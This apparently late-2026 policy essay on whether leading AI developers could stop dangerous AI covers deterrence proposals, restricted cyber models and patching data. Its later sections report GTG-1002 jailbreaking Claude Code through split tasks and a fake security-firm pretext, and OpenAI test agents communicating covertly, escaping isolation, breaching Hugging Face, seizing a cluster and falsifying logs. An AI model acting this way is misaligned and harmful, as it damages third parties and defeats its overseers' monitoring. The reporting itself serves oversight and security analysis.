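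Nearly all of this is meant to keep criminal groups from getting a dangerous model. It assumes that export officials can trace chips through resellers, that developers can keep secrets, and that governments are willing to police their own territory. Rival powers would also have to enforce similar rules, since smugglers could work through any country that didn't. These powers share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The strategy doesn't say that a leading developer would find and disable an AI that a criminal group already had.

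The two parts of the strategy also conflict, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out. The paper was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI. Mutual sabotage requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. Nobody knows whether such a level exists. A well-funded criminal group may have better hackers than a poor state, and a flaw that lets Chinese intelligence into an American laboratory may let others in too.

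Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse under mutual sabotage as low, but the risk of war as high. They think mutual sabotage would be stable only while rivals could see and reach each other's projects. They think rivals probably can today, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

### Red lines, escalation and stolen models

Deterrence works best when everyone knows what will trigger a response. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that mutual assured destruction has an unmistakable trigger, a nuclear attack, but that AI development has no equally clear line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the MAIM proposal in its current form doesn't meet established conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

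Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. States could also clarify their limits through talks, or by using small acts of sabotage to warn of larger ones.

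This is a good reply to the demand for precision, but it doesn't solve the problem of detecting when a rival crosses the line. A blackout is visible to everyone, whereas a company's shift from AI-assisted to autonomous research takes place on its own computers. Rivals would have to judge it from spies' reports, and the CIA's estimates of the Soviet bomb show how wrong such judgements can be. One critic, David Abecassis, also worries that a recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, which would leave rivals little time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if those projections proved too optimistic.

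Another objection is that the threat of sabotage won't deter a determined state, because the worst outcome of ignoring the threat is losing a project it would have to give up anyway if it obeyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and if it refused all talks, its rivals would know what it intended. They also expect the state to fear escalation beyond the loss of one project.

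That last reason depends on the fear of escalation, and the risk of escalation is also the strongest objection to the strategy. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that cyberattacks may stop working if AI systems find and repair the flaws in a data centre's software, which might leave a rival no option except missiles. The rival could also attack a data centre in the mistaken belief that its opponent was training a dangerous system there. Deterrence works only if everyone who matters knows about the threat and believes it, and in a crisis somebody may not have heard about it.

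Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM by arguing that such dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. States that feared domination would consider sabotage even without a proposed framework, and they think agreed steps and inspections would make those states less likely to act in panic. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because sabotage stops a project just as well when nobody knows who did it. But the victim may blame the wrong country and retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say whether deterrence would raise it more. Their uncertainty seems fair, since the framework could well be better than uncontrolled sabotage and still be very dangerous.

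They mainly argue against the view that the United States should race to build AGI before its rivals, but their argument is also relevant to whether a leader would have a usable lead. They argue that the next improvement might never be the one that lets its owner dominate everyone else. A leader might need to be 15 levels of capability ahead rather than one, and theft and sabotage could prevent it from ever getting that far.

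Theft is the more immediate problem. Security specialists use a five-level scale on which the highest level can withstand priority operations by the most capable states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three and could not reach level four or five within a few months. A state that stole a model's weights could close much of the gap at once, if it had the skill to use and improve them. Fuchs's spying helped the Soviet Union in a similar way, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas stolen weights are a finished product that needs only computers to run.

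Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a game to show how this affects the decision to race. Proponents of racing see a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff from racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

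| | Rival doesn't race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You don't race | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 1 |

The paper says that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true if "dominant" means strictly better in every case. But in this table, racing is never worse for a country than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so the numbers alone don't justify restraint. The paper also relies on the claims that holding back makes a rival less likely to race and that deterrence and agreements can reduce the danger further. It stresses that its numbers only rank the outcomes, and that the two countries were not yet in a full race when it was published.

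Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also explain why sabotage could only buy time. Attacks on large data centres don't stop people from inventing better algorithms and chips, or ways to spread training across many sites. Eventually, a system beyond today's frontier might not need a large data centre. Even if the great powers had a perfect agreement not to provoke each other, they could then still face dangerous systems built by people who weren't party to it.

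### How a leader might reassure others

Any state strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project would frighten other states, including those with harmless projects. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use such a lead in AI to destroy them. They note that Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence, but do not consider whether a state could earn that trust.

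Earning adversaries' trust would be difficult for two reasons. First, a penalty that restrains the United States today might be trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. Second, adversaries might believe one president's promise but fear the next president, or fear that power would change the president who made it.

Many ordinary ways of showing good faith fail as a result. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to any leader, and an aggressive leader also expects to gain 50 later by dominating others. Both a peaceful and an aggressive leader would sacrifice 8 now to prevent the war, but only the aggressive leader would sacrifice 12. Making a sacrifice therefore can't prove peaceful intentions, because the aggressive leader has more to gain from it.

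A penalty that applies only if the leader later attacks works better. If an aggressive leader would gain 50 from domination but forfeit a deposit of 60 by attacking, it would lose 10 overall and have no reason to attack. Patell and Guest suggest placing a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. However, if AI raised the gain from domination to 500, a deposit of 60 would no longer be enough. A powerful aggressor might also take the chips back by force.

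The strongest form of reassurance would make the attack impossible. For example, developers could train American AI systems to refuse to help attack other countries. But nobody can yet make an AI refuse reliably. Adversaries would also have to verify that the systems they knew about would refuse and that there were no secret ones. Even a system that refused today might help build a successor that didn't. Drexler's older idea of "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, raises similar problems.

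Patell and Guest find more modest measures easier to defend. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, reduce the secrecy around weapons developed with AI, and give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. These measures would not reassure an adversary that was certain the United States would win and be hostile. Real adversaries would be unsure of both, so a little reassurance might keep them from starting a war. This is the paper's best point, but it also means the measures would be least effective when the American lead was most obvious.

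This kind of restraint would make it harder for the leader to stop dangerous AI abroad. An AI that reliably respected other countries' sovereignty wouldn't break into a foreign server, even to delete a rogue system, unless that country agreed. To allow this, the United States would need to build in exceptions, and those exceptions would worry its adversaries.

### Reactors, data centres and copied files

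A large AI training project has much in common with a nuclear programme. It needs scarce equipment from a few suppliers, uses a lot of electricity, and occupies buildings that satellites can see. A government can block some of its supplies, inspect the site or, in the worst case, attack it. The nuclear record is therefore a reasonable guide to what could happen if a small state tried to train a frontier model from scratch. It suggests that stronger states could often delay the project if they found it in time and weren't afraid of the response.

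The nuclear comparison fails once a trained model has been copied outside the data centre. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what is left, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Bombing the data centre afterwards would destroy the equipment but not the copies held elsewhere. Iran's missing uranium is a milder version of this problem, because the most portable part of a programme is also the part an attack is most likely to miss. The problem is worse for AI because a stolen model can be copied thousands of times, whereas hiding Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium doesn't increase the amount.

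Nuclear non-proliferation has also had an advantage that AI lacks, because uranium and plutonium are so hard to make or steal. This is the main reason that, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has built a nuclear bomb. Governments have therefore had to watch a few dozen states rather than thousands of groups and individuals. Chip controls could similarly help governments against people who want to train a dangerous model, but much less against people who download one.

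Secrecy is harder to judge. A covert training project has to hide its electricity use and purchases, much as Iraq had to hide its enrichment equipment. But inspectors at Osirak knew they were looking at a reactor, while a data centre that trains a dangerous model can look exactly like one that runs a shopping website, and the same chips can do both.

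## What leading developers did with restricted cyber models in 2026

For much of 2026, two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had AI models that were better at breaking into computers than anything a criminal group or a weak state could download. This gave them a good opportunity to stop dangerous AI built by smaller actors, but there is no public sign that either company set out to disable anyone else's system. They mainly gave their models to selected defenders, who could then repair their software before attackers had equally good tools. They also closed the accounts of customers who misused their services.

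### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own code. Anthropic (2026) named eleven founding partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, according to Quartz (2026).

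Anthropic restricted the model because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, as its *Project Glasswing* (2026) admitted in May. In June the company added about 150 partner organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic, a private company, chose the 200 partners, which are a small start compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said would probably need similar tools.

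OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is more like a product that customers need approval to use. Ordinary versions of the leading models often refuse security work, because a request to test an attack looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital's engineer or a thief. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting such refusals. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two access tiers, Blue and Red, for approved defenders. The Red tier includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can find zero-days and combine several flaws into a working attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Other organisations get the models through security companies' products.

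OpenAI had just delayed a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, because of its hacking abilities. When it began releasing Astra in September, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers could use the full capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak.

Both programmes are forms of hardening, and the security testing OpenAI advertises to Daybreak users is done "with permission". The protection they give depends on whether people repair the flaws.

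### Finding flaws was easier than fixing them

Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic's May update gives no total for the partners' fixes, so Mozilla's success in fixing flaws may not be typical.

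The record for open-source software is more complete because Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a mailing list for security specialists, reproduces the early figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures. Both sets cover all Claude models, not just Mythos Preview.

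| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6 per cent of the reported flaws by May and 12 per cent by November. Only 1.7 per cent of the candidates had a known patch by November, though many candidates may not be real flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94 per cent of those.

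Human labor limits how quickly flaws are fixed, because people have to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, write a report, and then design and test a repair. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in September. The ledger and the summary count already disagreed then, when VulnCheck noted that the summary gave 421 patches and the ledger 202. Garrity says Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, which may explain some of the difference. Even the higher count leaves nearly nine in ten reported flaws without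 a known patch.

He also doubts that the flaws were very dangerous, since attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he credits to Anthropic. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because attackers ignore nearly all flaws. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the American government's list of exploited flaws by mid-November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). VulnCheck's own list uses different criteria, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but 2 in 442 is not unusually low.

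By his figures, about 1,650 of Anthropic's findings repeated flaws already on record. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to control computers remotely, have also seen several cases in which an AI tool found a flaw and a different researcher then found it independently. Such overlap helps the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but only if the defender removes the flaws. If a flaw waits months for a fix, the same overlap makes an attacker more likely to find it in the meantime.

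Anthropic tried to speed up fixes by sending more reports straight to maintainers. By October it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who had agreed to take them, and it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and went through 34. He judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor. In August, Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, according to The Next Web (2026). The credits help maintainers automate repairs, but a person still has to approve each patch.

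Daybreak's figures look far better than Glasswing's, but they aren't a fair measure of whether it works better. In June, OpenAI reported that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed. Those findings predate Astra, and OpenAI's customers decided for themselves what to count. The customers were also repairing their own code and had staff to do it, which explains part of the difference. Anthropic saw the same pattern when business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an ordinary public model.

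Microsoft, which also has plenty of engineers, shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in the first eleven months of 2026, or over 460 a month, compared with about 100 a month the year before. Hackaday credits AI tools for the volume. A leader's head start thus helps large software companies the most. A small hospital benefits when it installs their updates, but until then each patch can make it less safe by showing attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one criminal operation that no longer needs a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack.

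### How much time the lead gives defenders

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, has measured the lead directly. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3. The test is easier than a real attack on a well-run firm because the simulated company had no defenders and the model started with access to the network.

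AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares downloadable models with closed ones. The best downloadable model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on short tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older, on long simulated attacks. The lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

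Other estimates are similar. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a GPT model from six months earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that open-weight models generally lag by about 4 months. But the lag varies by model and test. In July, Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American assessment of its cyber abilities, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

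A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert needs to complete it, and estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the lag is *L* months and the doubling time is *d* months, the leader's model can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as the lagging model can.

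- With a lag of 4 months, 2^(4/4.7) is about 1.8.
- With a lag of 7 months, 2^(7/4.7) is about 2.8.

If the best downloadable model can reliably do tasks that take an expert an hour, the best closed model can do tasks that take an expert between about 1 hour 50 minutes and 2 hours 50 minutes, an advantage that is useful but far from decisive.

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, so the same calculation for 2025 turns a lag of 6 to 10 months into a factor of about 1.7 to 2.4. The lag became shorter in months, but the difference in ability stayed about the same or grew because progress sped up. The months matter more to someone who has to repair software, since a volunteer maintainer doesn't patch any faster when the leading model improves.

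Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. If the doubling time fell to three months, for example, the same lag would mean a factor of 2.5 to 5. AISI also warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match these jumps.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two versions of Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newer version took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing in a typical run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test doesn't prove that Astra could break into any well-defended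 company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

If the lag of 4 to 7 months also held for Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, a downloadable model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. That rough projection makes the pace of patching look alarming. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in their systems "within hours, not days".

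### GTG-1002 and the closing of accounts

Leading developers act directly against people who misuse their own services. The best-known case involves a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic called the group behind it GTG-1002 and was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

The spies used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important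 decisions per target. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic investigated for ten days. It closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and shared what it knew with the authorities. This is close to what supporters of the claim expect of a responsible leader. The company noticed a dangerous use of AI and acted, and it needed nobody's permission to close accounts on its own service.

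But the group had already broken into a small number of its targets. After Anthropic closed its accounts, the group still had its staff, its other tools and whatever it had stolen, and it could open new accounts under false names or change supplier. Anthropic could see the attack only because the spies sent every request through Anthropic's computers. Nine months later, they could have avoided that by using GLM-5.2 instead, which performed about as well on AISI's simulated attacks as Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released two months after it caught the group.

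The example also shows that intentions are hard to judge from requests. Security firms do ask AI to attack their clients' systems, and Daybreak's Red tier exists for such work. A developer that blocked every suspicious request would have stopped GTG-1002 sooner but left many defenders without help.

### Why the leaders can't do this to a downloaded model

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer can't monitor their conversations or cut off their access. The model may still refuse harmful requests because its developer trained it to, but users can often undo that training. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a cyber task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again, without needing to undo the training.

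Running such a model can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

The remaining option would be to break into the attacker's computer and delete the model, which a private company cannot legally do. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to deliberately damage a computer without authorisation by sending it code. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 forbids unauthorised access and unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer. Neither law has a general exception for a company retaliating against a criminal, let alone one acting before the criminal has attacked anybody.

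The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let victims of a cyberattack enter the attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack. Congress didn't pass it. The bill would still have forbidden victims to destroy other people's data, so it wouldn't have allowed a leading developer to delete a stranger's copy of an open-weight model.

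There are good reasons for the ban. Attackers usually work through computers they have taken over, so a company that strikes back may damage a hospital's server instead of the criminal's. A counter-attack on a foreign state's hackers could also start a conflict that no government chose.

Courts can authorise some of what companies can't do alone. In 2021 an American court allowed the FBI to delete malicious programs from hundreds of private computers running Microsoft's email software, without asking the owners first. A few years later, Microsoft sued a group that used stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on its AI image service, and a court let it seize a website the group relied on. These cases are probably the closest thing to lawful suppression of AI misuse. But they took weeks or months, and an American judge can't authorise anyone to delete files in China. Mistakes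 also happen with a court's approval. In 2014 Microsoft obtained an order to take over web addresses that criminals were using, and cut off many innocent customers of the same provider.

Legally, then, a leading developer that detected a dangerous model on someone else's machine would have to tell the police, warn the likely victims and help them patch their systems. If the model's user was in a country that wouldn't cooperate, only warning and patching would help.

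### Distillation and access for competitors

Developers also restrict access in ways that protect their business. They have campaigned hardest against distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate millions of answers collected from a stronger one. This can cost far less than developing the stronger model did.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek to American lawmakers.

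The safety argument for stopping distillation is fairly good. Copying a model's abilities doesn't necessarily copy its safeguards, and if the copy is open-weight, anyone can download it. Distillation could also shorten the lag that gives defenders time to patch. The risk of distillation is one more reason to restrict the most dangerous models, since distilling a model requires access to its answers.

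However, the same rules protect Anthropic and OpenAI from cheaper competitors. Their terms forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models, even safe ones. Critics also find the complaint hypocritical, because the leading companies trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which is very little for AI training.

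Anthropic responded by improving detection, checking new accounts more strictly and sharing more information with other companies. This didn't visibly slow the Chinese laboratories. A few months later AISI measured a shorter lag than in 2025, and researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to the accusation, which remains unproven. Still, the campaign is discouraging for anyone who expects leading developers to keep dangerous abilities from others. They had a strong commercial motive, the offenders were using the developers' own service, and closing accounts was legal, yet they identified the campaigns they found only after millions of exchanges.

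OpenAI's decision about Cursor has much less to do with safety. Cursor makes a popular programming tool that lets users choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, whose AI division develops the rival Grok models, bought Cursor. OpenAI then announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models, with 12 November as the proposed cut-off date.

OpenAI's interest in this is understandable, because a competitor that owns Cursor could learn a great deal from how OpenAI's models perform there and might be tempted to train on their answers. Few companies would willingly supply their best product to a rival in that position. But Cursor's customers had done nothing wrong, and many had chosen the tool because it offered several models. The plan gave them about eleven weeks to find an alternative. It would also do little to hold back SpaceX, which has its own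 models and enormous data centres.

Anthropic had made a similar decision in June 2025, when it sharply reduced access for Windsurf, another programming tool, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf complained that it had less than a week's notice and had been willing to pay. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and another company bought Windsurf in July. Anthropic restored access once Windsurf no longer seemed likely to belong to a competitor, although the tool was no safer than it had been in June.

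## The 2026 breaches by the leaders' own AI agents

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their strongest cyber models to keep criminals and hostile states from misusing them. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. The claim that leading developers would stop dangerous AI assumes that they can trust their own systems and would notice danger in time. This danger should have been unusually easy for OpenAI to notice, because the agents ran on its own computers and left records there.

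### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a software flaw to retrieve a hidden item called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products. It tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the attack.

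Persistence was a problem because some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

The agents weren't supposed to communicate with each other, but on 8 July some that were stuck found a way to leave messages for others in a software service they all shared. They also got onto the internet. OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents did. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

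On 10 July an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The next day, agents used these and previously unknown flaws to start running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from having access to one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They also copied private data and code.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they reasoned that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them even to cheat. Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts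 that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

One agent noted that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, but treated another agent's go-ahead as permission and continued. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The objectors failed to stop the majority, but this was not a fair test of Zuckerberg's hope that many agents will keep one another in check, because these agents all belonged to one company, ran on very few models and were mostly trying to pass the same test.

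### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through automated monitoring that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. When it told the public on 16 July, it still didn't know who the attacker was.

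The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI was itself alerted on 19 July, after agents had turned to its internal systems, where they gained full control of a research cluster. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was when OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source of the attack on 21 July.

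By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for about a week. Many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish, and Hugging Face had dealt with the rest. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, blocked ExploitGym completely the next day, and by 23 July reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Since OpenAI took ten days to shut down every version on its own computers, a leading developer would probably need longer to shut down AI running on computers it doesn't control.

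OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. Agents first got unauthorised internet access in May, and late that month an internal team noticed both the access and the agents' messages. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders repaired the service and testing resumed on 7 July, but the people in charge of the response didn't know how extensively the agents had been communicating.

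OpenAI therefore detected several signs of danger without recognising what they meant. This is partly understandable, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert may look like proof that the test is working. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

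### How an open model helped the victim

Zuckerberg said that Hugging Face had used open models to patch its systems after the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mostly supports him. The company first tried leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

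However, the disclosure credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis. It doesn't name the model that helped detect the attack, or say that any model wrote the repairs.

The episode is still good evidence that a smaller actor can defend itself against a leader's agents with a model several months behind the best ones. Hugging Face needed nobody's permission, and running the model itself kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. The leaders' safeguards, which are meant to stop attackers, hindered Hugging Face's defence, while OpenAI's agents ran without them. Programmes such as Daybreak could solve this for approved defenders, but a company would have to be approved before an attack. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model of their own ready, and says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

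Hugging Face is also far better equipped than most victims. One reader commented under the disclosure that the big AI companies probably wouldn't rescue small firms, and asked whether a smaller model would be enough. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four small machines. But the open model helped only after the agents had spent a weekend inside. The agents also had a narrow goal that had little to do with Hugging Face itself. A leader that deliberately attacked a smaller company would be much harder to get rid of.

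### Breaches that came to light months later

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On 23 July it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations.

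Anthropic's breaches had a more mundane cause than OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the public registry's security system removed it. The third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

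Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but a leading developer runs so many tests that rare failures still happen.

An AI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government received a report of the breach on 10 September, the longest reporting delay among the cases with exact dates.

| Case | Breach began | Report to those affected | Delay |
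|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | April, in the earliest case | 27 July | 88 to 117 days, in the earliest case |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days |

The delay at Hugging Face was the shortest, but Hugging Face already knew it had been attacked. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and learned of the breaches only because Anthropic looked for them. The table leaves out any breaches that no company has found or disclosed, which could have lasted longer. Google has had a case involving Gemini and three companies, and Meta has had one involving one of its own models.

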